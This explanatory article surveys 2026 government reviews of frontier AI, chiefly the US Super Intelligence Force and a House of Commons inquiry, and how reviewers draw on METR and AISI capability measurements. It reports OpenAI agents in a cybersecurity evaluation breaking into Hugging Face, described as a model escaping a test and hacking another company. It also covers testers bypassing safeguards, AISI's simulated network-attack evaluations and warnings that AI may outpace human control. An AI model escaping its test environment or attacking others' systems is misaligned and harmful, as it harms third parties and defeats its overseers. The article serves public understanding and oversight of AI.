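# Government reviews of rapid AI development and national responses to frontier capability growth

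## What government AI reviews are and what prompts them

A government review of AI is an official inquiry that gathers evidence about the technology and advises a government or parliament on policy. Some reviews have a deadline and end with a report. Others are standing bodies that publish for as long as the state funds them. Very few can make rules themselves, so their advice takes effect only if a minister, legislature or regulator chooses to adopt it.

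Most of the recent government AI reviews concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can lose that status within a year as more capable ones appear. A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A government review differs from pre-release testing, in which a government body or an outside evaluator examines one model before its developer releases it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.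 METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had kept to its own safety thresholds or to assess what the law should be. A government conducting a review can use such a test as evidence, but it also has to consider what a rule would cost and whether anyone could enforce it, which model tests don't measure.

### The main kinds of review

An executive task force is usually the quickest kind of review to set up, because a president or prime minister can staff it from inside the government. The current US example is the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report to President Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A government that wants a review that relies less on its own officials can turn to an independent expert group. California Governor Gavin Newsom did this in September 2024 after vetoing a frontier AI safety bill, and the group published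 its final report in June 2025.

Parliaments also run inquiries, which can be uncomfortable for the government. In October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began one on AI adoption, safety and governance. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that members first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and ended the day with senior government officials. The committee will keep the inquiry open as individual pieces of work conclude, rather than work towards a single final report, so that members can return to unanswered questions.

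A regulator can also review a market that falls within its remit. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did so in May 2023 for foundation models, which are models trained on vast amounts of data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. In the launch document, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), officials picked three themes: barriers to entry in developing the models, the effect on competition in other markets such as search, and consumer protection. They also listed what they would leave to others, including the risks of artificial general intelligence, effects on jobs, and copyright. So the review could have been excellent and still have had nothing to offer on most of what worries people about frontier AI. (It is common to call it a market study. The law firm Bird & Bird noted that it was only a market review, which is distinct from that more formal procedure.)

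The staff of a standing technical institute run experiments themselves. The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. It tests models and advises the government but is not a regulator. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The UK government says it wants this expertise in-house so that it can understand the systems as they evolve. An international scientific panel brings together experts from many countries to summarize the research for all those countries. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025.

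### Why speed is a special problem

The CMA invited comments on 4 May 2023 and published its report on 18 September, 137 days later. That was quick for a public authority and fast enough for the time. The median gap between one leading developer's frontier releases was about 170 days in 2023, according to a tracker cited by the trade magazine R&D World. In the first part of 2026, the gap had fallen to 49 days, according to the same tracker. A review of the same length would now span nearly three releases from a single company, and the models examined in the first week would be out of date before the report was drafted.

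Legislation is even slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that the Commission had written for other kinds of systems.

Working faster would help only up to a point. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows yet which of its effects will matter. By the time the harm is clear, firms, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could later correct at low cost, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve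 the problem.

The dilemma applies more strongly to some frontier AI models than to others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it quickly, even if many customers complain. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers set during training), and nobody can recall the copies, so control becomes difficult on the day of release. Such releases are not rare. R&D World lists three within roughly three weeks in April 2026, from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

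### How fast the models are improving

The figure reviewers see most often is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. In the paper, it was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

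A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours, not to how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used for comparison are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project.

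In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) because the best models had become too capable for the old tasks. METR had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Information's account of the result, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

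A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. The EU's AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. In that time, task length would grow about 52-fold at a doubling time of seven months, and more than 2,000-fold at 3.6 months. An error of a few months in the doubling time therefore matters a lot to anyone drafting a law. The second figure is not a forecast, since no one knows whether the trend will last that long.

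AISI has measured something similar for hacking, using self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a security weakness, with a required success rate of 80%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

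AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), which understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The estimates could also be too high, because only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Using METR's data, AISI gets a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, which is somewhat reassuring because it is close to AISI's own cyber figure. But both organisations rely on tidy tasks with a clear right answer, so this agreement doesn't rule out a shared flaw.

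For a government review, METR's measured trend is probably a fair guide to work that a computer can check, including a good deal of hacking, and a poor guide to most other jobs. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the benchmark trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds much shorter time horizons in real work. He also finds that at OpenAI, horizons at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

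Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and its rough estimate that the use of AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a government that tracked only training compute would have missed the acceleration. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens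 needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

However, outsiders cannot check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also conceded that its comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the result.

### The events of 2026

When the CMA launched its review in 2023, its leaders cited heavy investment and chatbots that had gone mainstream within six months. The current wave of reviews has been prompted much more by security scares.

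It began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to about 50 vetted partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, and R&D World reports that the partners together found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model was also the first to complete AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. The simulated network was considerably easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and the attacker started inside it. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government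 early access to certain models.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. Another incident that year involved access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the AI agents' hacking by calling for a voluntary global slowdown among frontier developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it.

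Mythos Preview had shown what an attacker could do with a model, but the Hugging Face incident involved no human attacker, and this changed what officials wanted to know. For example, under its reported charter, the Super Intelligence Force would examine whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. The House of Commons committee instead based its inquiry on whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts, and warnings from senior security figures.

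Whatever prompts it, a review has to answer three questions: what is happening, whether the government should act now, and with which instrument. People who agree on one can still disagree on the next. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) calls that timescale an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom think in terms of years. All of them read the same METR reports, but they could reasonably want different things from a government this winter. Someone sure that the government should act now must still choose between licensing, technical standards, disclosure duties, outside audits and public money for research. AISI had been testing models for the British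 government for about three years when Liam Byrne, chair of the British inquiry, complained after its first day that senior officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act".

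## How a review is set up

Seven choices shape a government review: who commissions it, what question it must answer, who sits on it, whether it can compel evidence, when it must finish, whether it publishes its findings, and whether anyone has to reply to them. The White House and a House of Commons committee each began a review of frontier AI in October 2026, and the two reviews differed on nearly all of these choices.

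President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October in a social media post. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry with a hearing on 13 October and published a first report on 18 November. News coverage up to 4 December mentions no report from the Force, which still has time to produce one.

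### Who commissions it and what it asks

A president can end a task force as easily as he set it up, and so can his successor. A Commons select committee picks its own inquiries, so ministers can't stop it from examining their work. A legislature can also write a review into law, which makes it hard for the executive to drop. The US Congress did this when it required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the military implications of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The statute, as given in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, lists the members by office and names the co-chairs. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon would have until 1 April 2026 to set the committee up.

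The question a review is given limits the answers it can reach. *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Force's members must recommend what role the federal government should play in AI and consider how agencies could use their existing authority to respond better to breaches and hacks. Hindustan Times lists many more subjects, including banking, energy, transport, farming, the water supply, biosecurity, civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation, which is a lot to cover in 120 days. The mandate also tilts the result a little, because officials who start from existing authority and the costs of over-regulation will probably not propose a draft statute, though nothing in the reported mandate forbids it.

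The first meeting narrowed the work. As Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, members agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, an outside panel of scientists and executives. It will cover three risk areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can do harm as well as good
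- "model control and accountability"

Members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account of the meeting that NDTV carried.

The Commons committee's questions leaned toward regulation. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists sample questions for the four companies, including whether the law should require safety testing before release and what prevents a race to the bottom. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Wired that the hearing was meant to expose the companies' differences and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. This is hardly neutral fact-finding, but Byrne stated his aim publicly, so readers of the committee's report can allow for it.

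### Insiders and independents

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. His three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

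Officials who run a review have an advantage over a university panel because they can carry out their own recommendations, while the panel would have to persuade them first. Michael is building the channel through which companies will report incidents, and Clayton co-leads a working group on the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Justice Department has set up its own task force as the main point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force will organise the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

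The disadvantage is that the members are reviewing their own administration's policy and reporting to the president who set it. Trump has already rejected calls for more regulation, so an official who came to favour it would have to tell him he was wrong. Some members also have ties to the industry. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that Michael was chief business officer at Uber. Their experience of how technology companies work is useful, but it doesn't make them independent.

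The reported charter also names two external participants, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Their status could matter under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires a committee that gives the US government outside advice to have a public charter and hold open meetings. The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), for example, states the board's legal authority, scope and duties. But the Act exempts groups whose members are all federal officials. In 2005, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force that outsiders could take part in such a group without bringing it under the Act, as long as they had no vote or veto. That could explain why Sacks and Rice are participants and not members.

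The Commons committee has 11 members: seven from Labour, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Labour is in government, but none of the members is a minister, and they have criticised the government's approach. They depend on witnesses for technical knowledge, so the choice of witnesses matters a great deal. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three groups of witnesses for the first day, with one hour for each group: critics of the industry, the four companies and government officials. The four critics included Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI. No witness was called as an independent sceptic of the risks.

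Britain has conflicts of interest too. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked about Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI and chaired ARIA, a public research funding agency. Clifford planned to remain chair while working for Anthropic, which Onwurah called a clear conflict of interest. People who understand frontier AI well enough to review it have often worked for a frontier developer or will soon work for one.

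Independent reviewers are better placed than insiders to say that a government's policy is failing, but less able to change it. A government that wants both criticism and change could have officials run the review and outsiders publish their own assessment. The science advisers' report could partly serve as that outside assessment for the Force if the White House publishes it and the advisers feel free to disagree.

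### The power to compel evidence

The committee's powers come mainly from Standing Order No. 152 of the House of Commons, which lets it send for "persons, papers and records". These powers are limited in practice. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018. The political strategist Dominic Cummings also refused, and in 2019 the House admonished him for contempt but imposed no further penalty. The committee also cannot summon members of either House, so it could not have ordered Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, to attend, because he sits in the House of Lords.

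So the committee relied on publicity. It published its letters of invitation, and all four companies sent someone. At the hearing, they took positions in front of each other. As Infobae reported, Lord Booth-Smith said rules should be mandatory, and OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said some elements should be, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative would say only that the company's priority was standards, and Meta's pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the British regime was voluntary for now.

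MPs can get a company to make a claim this way, but they usually can't check it. Duff Gordon told them that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It may well be, but the committee had no test results of its own to check his account against. It could draw firmer conclusions where the companies' accounts differed. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the evidence showed companies applying different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether they had met them.

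Committees also send written questions with a deadline. Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September, asked for answers by 18 September, and said she would publish both letters. This process is quick, but the answers may not contain much. Narayan took one week to reply to a letter from Byrne about AI regulation. He wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), which does not commit it to any action.

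No published account says the Force can compel evidence, but its members' agencies can. The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, and the Justice Department can obtain subpoenas in its investigations. If the members used those powers within their legal limits, they could probably learn far more than a select committee can. So far they have emphasised consultation. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the Force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

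### The deadline

Sources disagree about when the Force's 120 days began. STL.News reported the deadline on 4 October without tying it to the charter, and a count from that day ends on 1 February 2027. Gold and Stan both count from 15 October, when members adopted the charter, which gives 12 February. The later date seems more likely, since Gold was working from the Force's own announcement. *The Task Force Is Real*, from the Substack newsletter The White Rabbit Report (2026), says the charter allows the deadline to be extended, but it is a weak source for this claim.

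If AI time horizons double every four months, a rate assumed here for illustration, they grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) during a review that lasts *m* months.

- The Commons committee took 36 days from its first hearing to its report, or 1.2 months. Growth is 2^(1.2/4), about 1.2 times.
- The Force has 120 days, or 3.9 months. Growth is 2^(3.9/4), about 2 times.
- California's expert group took 261 days from Governor Newsom's announcement to its final report, or 8.6 months. Growth is 2^(8.6/4), about 4.4 times.

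The four-month doubling time lies between METR's recent figure of 3.6 months and the five months that *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) gave Parliament for AISI's cyber tasks. Using either figure instead barely changes the result for the Commons committee, but the result ranges from 1.7 to 2.1 times for the Force and from 3.3 to 5.2 times for a review as long as California's. Capabilities therefore change more during a slow review, and the amount of change is also more uncertain.

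The calculation leaves out several things. Capability jumps when a developer releases a model, so it might not change during a 36-day inquiry, and then a release the week after the report might make the findings out of date. A doubled time horizon also doesn't mean doubled danger or usefulness. And findings go out of date at very different speeds. A measurement of what the best model can do may last a few months, but the finding that AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation will hold until somebody changes the arrangement. A review that mostly studies institutions can therefore take longer than one that mostly studies models.

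The length of a review also depends on where the count starts. Byrne's committee had already run an inquiry into AI and the workforce, which UK Parliament lists as starting on 10 March 2026. At a hearing on 8 July, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Byrne said members were wrapping it up. The November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), cites evidence from that inquiry. Counting from March, the committee took 253 days, nearly as long as California's group, and the same formula gives growth of about 4.2 times. The earlier inquiry was mainly about jobs, so a fair count falls somewhere between 36 and 253 days.

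A slower British inquiry examined more kinds of harm than Byrne's committee did in its much shorter one, but it reached the same main recommendation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began its work on AI regulation on 25 July 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026). It collected written evidence before its first public hearing and reported in September 2026, nearly 14 months after it began. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes the report's coverage of discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. The report calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, as Byrne's committee did.

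This suggests that a fast review loses less than it seems to when it only has to decide whether the government should act. Depth matters more once someone has to write the rule, because a badly drawn definition can cover the wrong companies or miss those it was meant for. Byrne's committee has tried to combine speed with depth by publishing early and continuing the inquiry, and it called for evidence on an international convention on the day its first report came out.

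### Publication and reply

The committee publishes its reports, transcripts and much of its correspondence. By long-standing convention, the British government replies to a select committee report within two months, so this reply is due by about 18 January 2027. The inquiry itself took 36 days. The government can reject every recommendation, but its reply has to be public, and the committee can call ministers back to defend it. UK Parliament says the committee will track what happens to its recommendations.

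The chairs of the Commons committees can also question the prime minister together, through the Liaison Committee. Andy Burnham appeared before it on 30 November. He said AI was at a "tipping point" and announced a new Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. His appearance came 12 days after Byrne's report but was not the formal reply to it.

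The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the published accounts mentions a duty to release the report or to say which recommendations the president rejects. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether the members found little or the White House ignored their findings.

Two older reviews fall between these cases. Three scholars led Newsom's group in California: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft in March 2025 and took public comments before finishing it. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in August 2018, with 15 commissioners under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Other commissioners came from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so the commission was independent of the administration but not of companies that sold to the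 government. A judge ruled in 2020 that the commission had to hold open meetings.

| | Super Intelligence Force | Commons committee | California expert group | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | President Trump | The committee itself | Governor Newsom | Congress |
| Question | What role the federal government should play | Which risks AI poses and which rules Britain needs | How California should govern frontier AI | What the US needs to do about AI for its national security |
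| Members | Federal officials, with outside participants | 11 MPs from three parties | Academics and policy experts | 15 commissioners, several from technology companies |
| Power to compel evidence | None reported, but members' agencies have powers | Yes, with weak enforcement | None | No subpoena power |
| Time to report | 120 days allowed | 36 days to first report | 261 days | About 30 months |
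| Growth in time horizon, if it doubles every 4 months | 2 times | 1.2 times | 4.4 times | About 200 times |
| Publication | No duty reported | Reports and evidence | Draft and final report | Interim and final reports |
| Duty to reply | None reported | Government, by convention | None | None |

The figure of 200 for the National Security Commission is only for comparison. Progress was slower in those years, and a doubling time of seven months would give about 20.

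### Whether a task force is enough

Two Democratic members of Congress objected to the Force almost immediately. Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, Hindustan Times reported. Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public relations exercise. Both objections reflect the view that a task force cannot replace enforceable law.

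The administration argues that dialogue will work better. Clayton expects ways of governing AI to develop through talks with the companies, and he points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve approach risk management. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports the administration's broader argument that a light touch and self-policing by companies are the best way to balance safety with rapid development. Trump also says regulation would hold the United States back in its competition with China.

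Companies know more about their models than officials do, and talks can move faster than Congress. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), companies that met US officials in December promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want the committee that will oversee this work to meet by 31 January 2027, before either possible deadline for the Force's report.

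Clayton's comparison with financial regulation weakens his argument. Banks take informal advice from the Federal Reserve seriously because it can examine them and issue binding orders. The SEC, which Clayton once chaired, can take companies to court. Congress gave both agencies those powers. The Force has no similar powers to use if talks fail, unless a frontier developer breaks an existing law. Trahan is right that this makes the arrangement fragile, since a new president could end it and a company could withdraw.

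Gottheimer's doubt is harder to settle before the Force reports. Byrne's committee can't make law either, and the British government may reject its proposed bill. But British ministers will have to give their reasons in public by about mid-January, whereas Trump could receive the Force's report in February and never say what was in it.

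## How reviewers find out what the newest models can do

Neither the Super Intelligence Force nor Byrne's committee tests AI models itself. Both rely on government testers, developers, their current and former employees, and independent evaluators such as METR. Incident records, surveys and forecasts fill some of the gaps. All of these sources can mislead, but not always in the same way, so a careful reviewer can check one against another.

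### One test from start to finish

AISI has tested how well a series of models can carry out the same simulated attack on a company network. The developer first has to give AISI access to the model, often before release. AISI's engineers then connect the model to a fictional company's network and give it the tools a hacker would use. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and tries to take it over. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, such as mapping the machines, stealing passwords and moving from one computer to the next, and counts how many the model completes. Staff run the test several times because results vary, and they cap the number of tokens the model can use in each attempt.

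The AI Security Institute's first published results covered seven models attempting a 32-step attack. With 10 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. None of the seven finished the attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with a cap of 100 million tokens and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with the same cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish, in two of ten attempts.

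More tokens alone took Opus 4.6 from about 10 steps to 16, so part of an apparent jump between models can come from how many tokens testers allow. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes and from about 3% to 56% for two. AISI could say that both models can finish the attack, but not which one is better at it.

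The test supports only the claim that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has let it in. It provides little evidence about the chance of a break-in at a real bank or hospital, because the simulated network had no active defenders and AISI didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms that a security team would have noticed.

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed five hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of tokens.

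AISI described this result as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models had done original security research of a kind its staff had not seen from a model before. But Zero Energy had no human defenders, and AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections.

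Those protections help, but testers found some way around the safeguards of every system they examined, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from Britain's technology department (DSIT). The time testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

### How a result reaches ministers

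AISI is part of DSIT, so ministers can see its findings before the public does. AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

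By mid-April, ministers had shared the Mythos result with businesses. In an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of hacking that used to require rare expertise. The law firm Wiggin notes that they cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

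The Zero Energy result reached the top of government even faster. AISI gave it to Andy Burnham before he spoke to MPs on 30 November, a day before publication. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and advised them to disconnect any system that doesn't need the internet. This is a sensible use of a test with no defenders, because the advice holds even if the success rate is different on real networks.

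### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly and that companies are now using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this is speeding up. The letter is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day.

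LBC reported that Burnham read several passages aloud to MPs. The directors considered it "highly uncertain" how far the trend will go. They could not say whether AI might one day develop its own successors without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In their conclusion, they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI on its current course could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

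They were more definite about recent events. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as writing that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, which is weaker than having evidence that the techniques will fail. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* describes a further worry in the letter, that signs of recursive self-improvement may become available only after it has begun.

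The Russian business outlet Inc. Russia explains how AI can cause trouble without completely replacing researchers. If it writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and mistakes those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Developers also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what AI can do. But shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

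The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which accompanied the letter, explains that people at the companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It, too, says progress could slow down as well as speed up. Burnham kept some of this caution when he read the words "highly uncertain" to MPs, but the Prime Minister's Office's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), left those words out and said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". A reviewer who relied on the press release would think the institute was surer than it is.

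The letter is best read as the judgement of well-informed people, not a measurement. The companies themselves supplied much of its evidence.

### What developers and their staff report

Anthropic reports that Claude models led 26% of its research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reports that its average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of AI agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), agents complete nearly half of the multi-hour research tasks at OpenAI without human help.

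Only the companies can collect figures like these, but the figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much they benefit from it. A twelvefold rise in agent hours could come with a large rise in discoveries or with a lot of discarded code. METR's study at Anthropic is more useful here because METR estimated how fast the models were improving, although outsiders can't check the redacted evidence.

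OpenAI has also proposed a common measure of capability that would rely mainly on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The number depends on the text and on how a company splits it into tokens, so two companies' values may not be comparable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this difficulty. He also says perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders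 can't check them.

Staff can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the race to build self-improving AI was "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

A reviewer should treat Hubinger's number as an informed opinion about the future, since no one has measured it. Testimony is more valuable when it concerns something the witness saw and an official could check, such as a test the company skipped or a result it didn't publish. Staff who fear losing their jobs may withhold that kind of information.

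### Incidents, surveys and forecasts

Incident records show what AI has done to real systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the UK government began its own investigation. Koopman (2026), in *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack*, called the break-in the first known case of a model escaping a test by itself and hacking another company. The incident showed that this can happen more clearly than any simulation could have.

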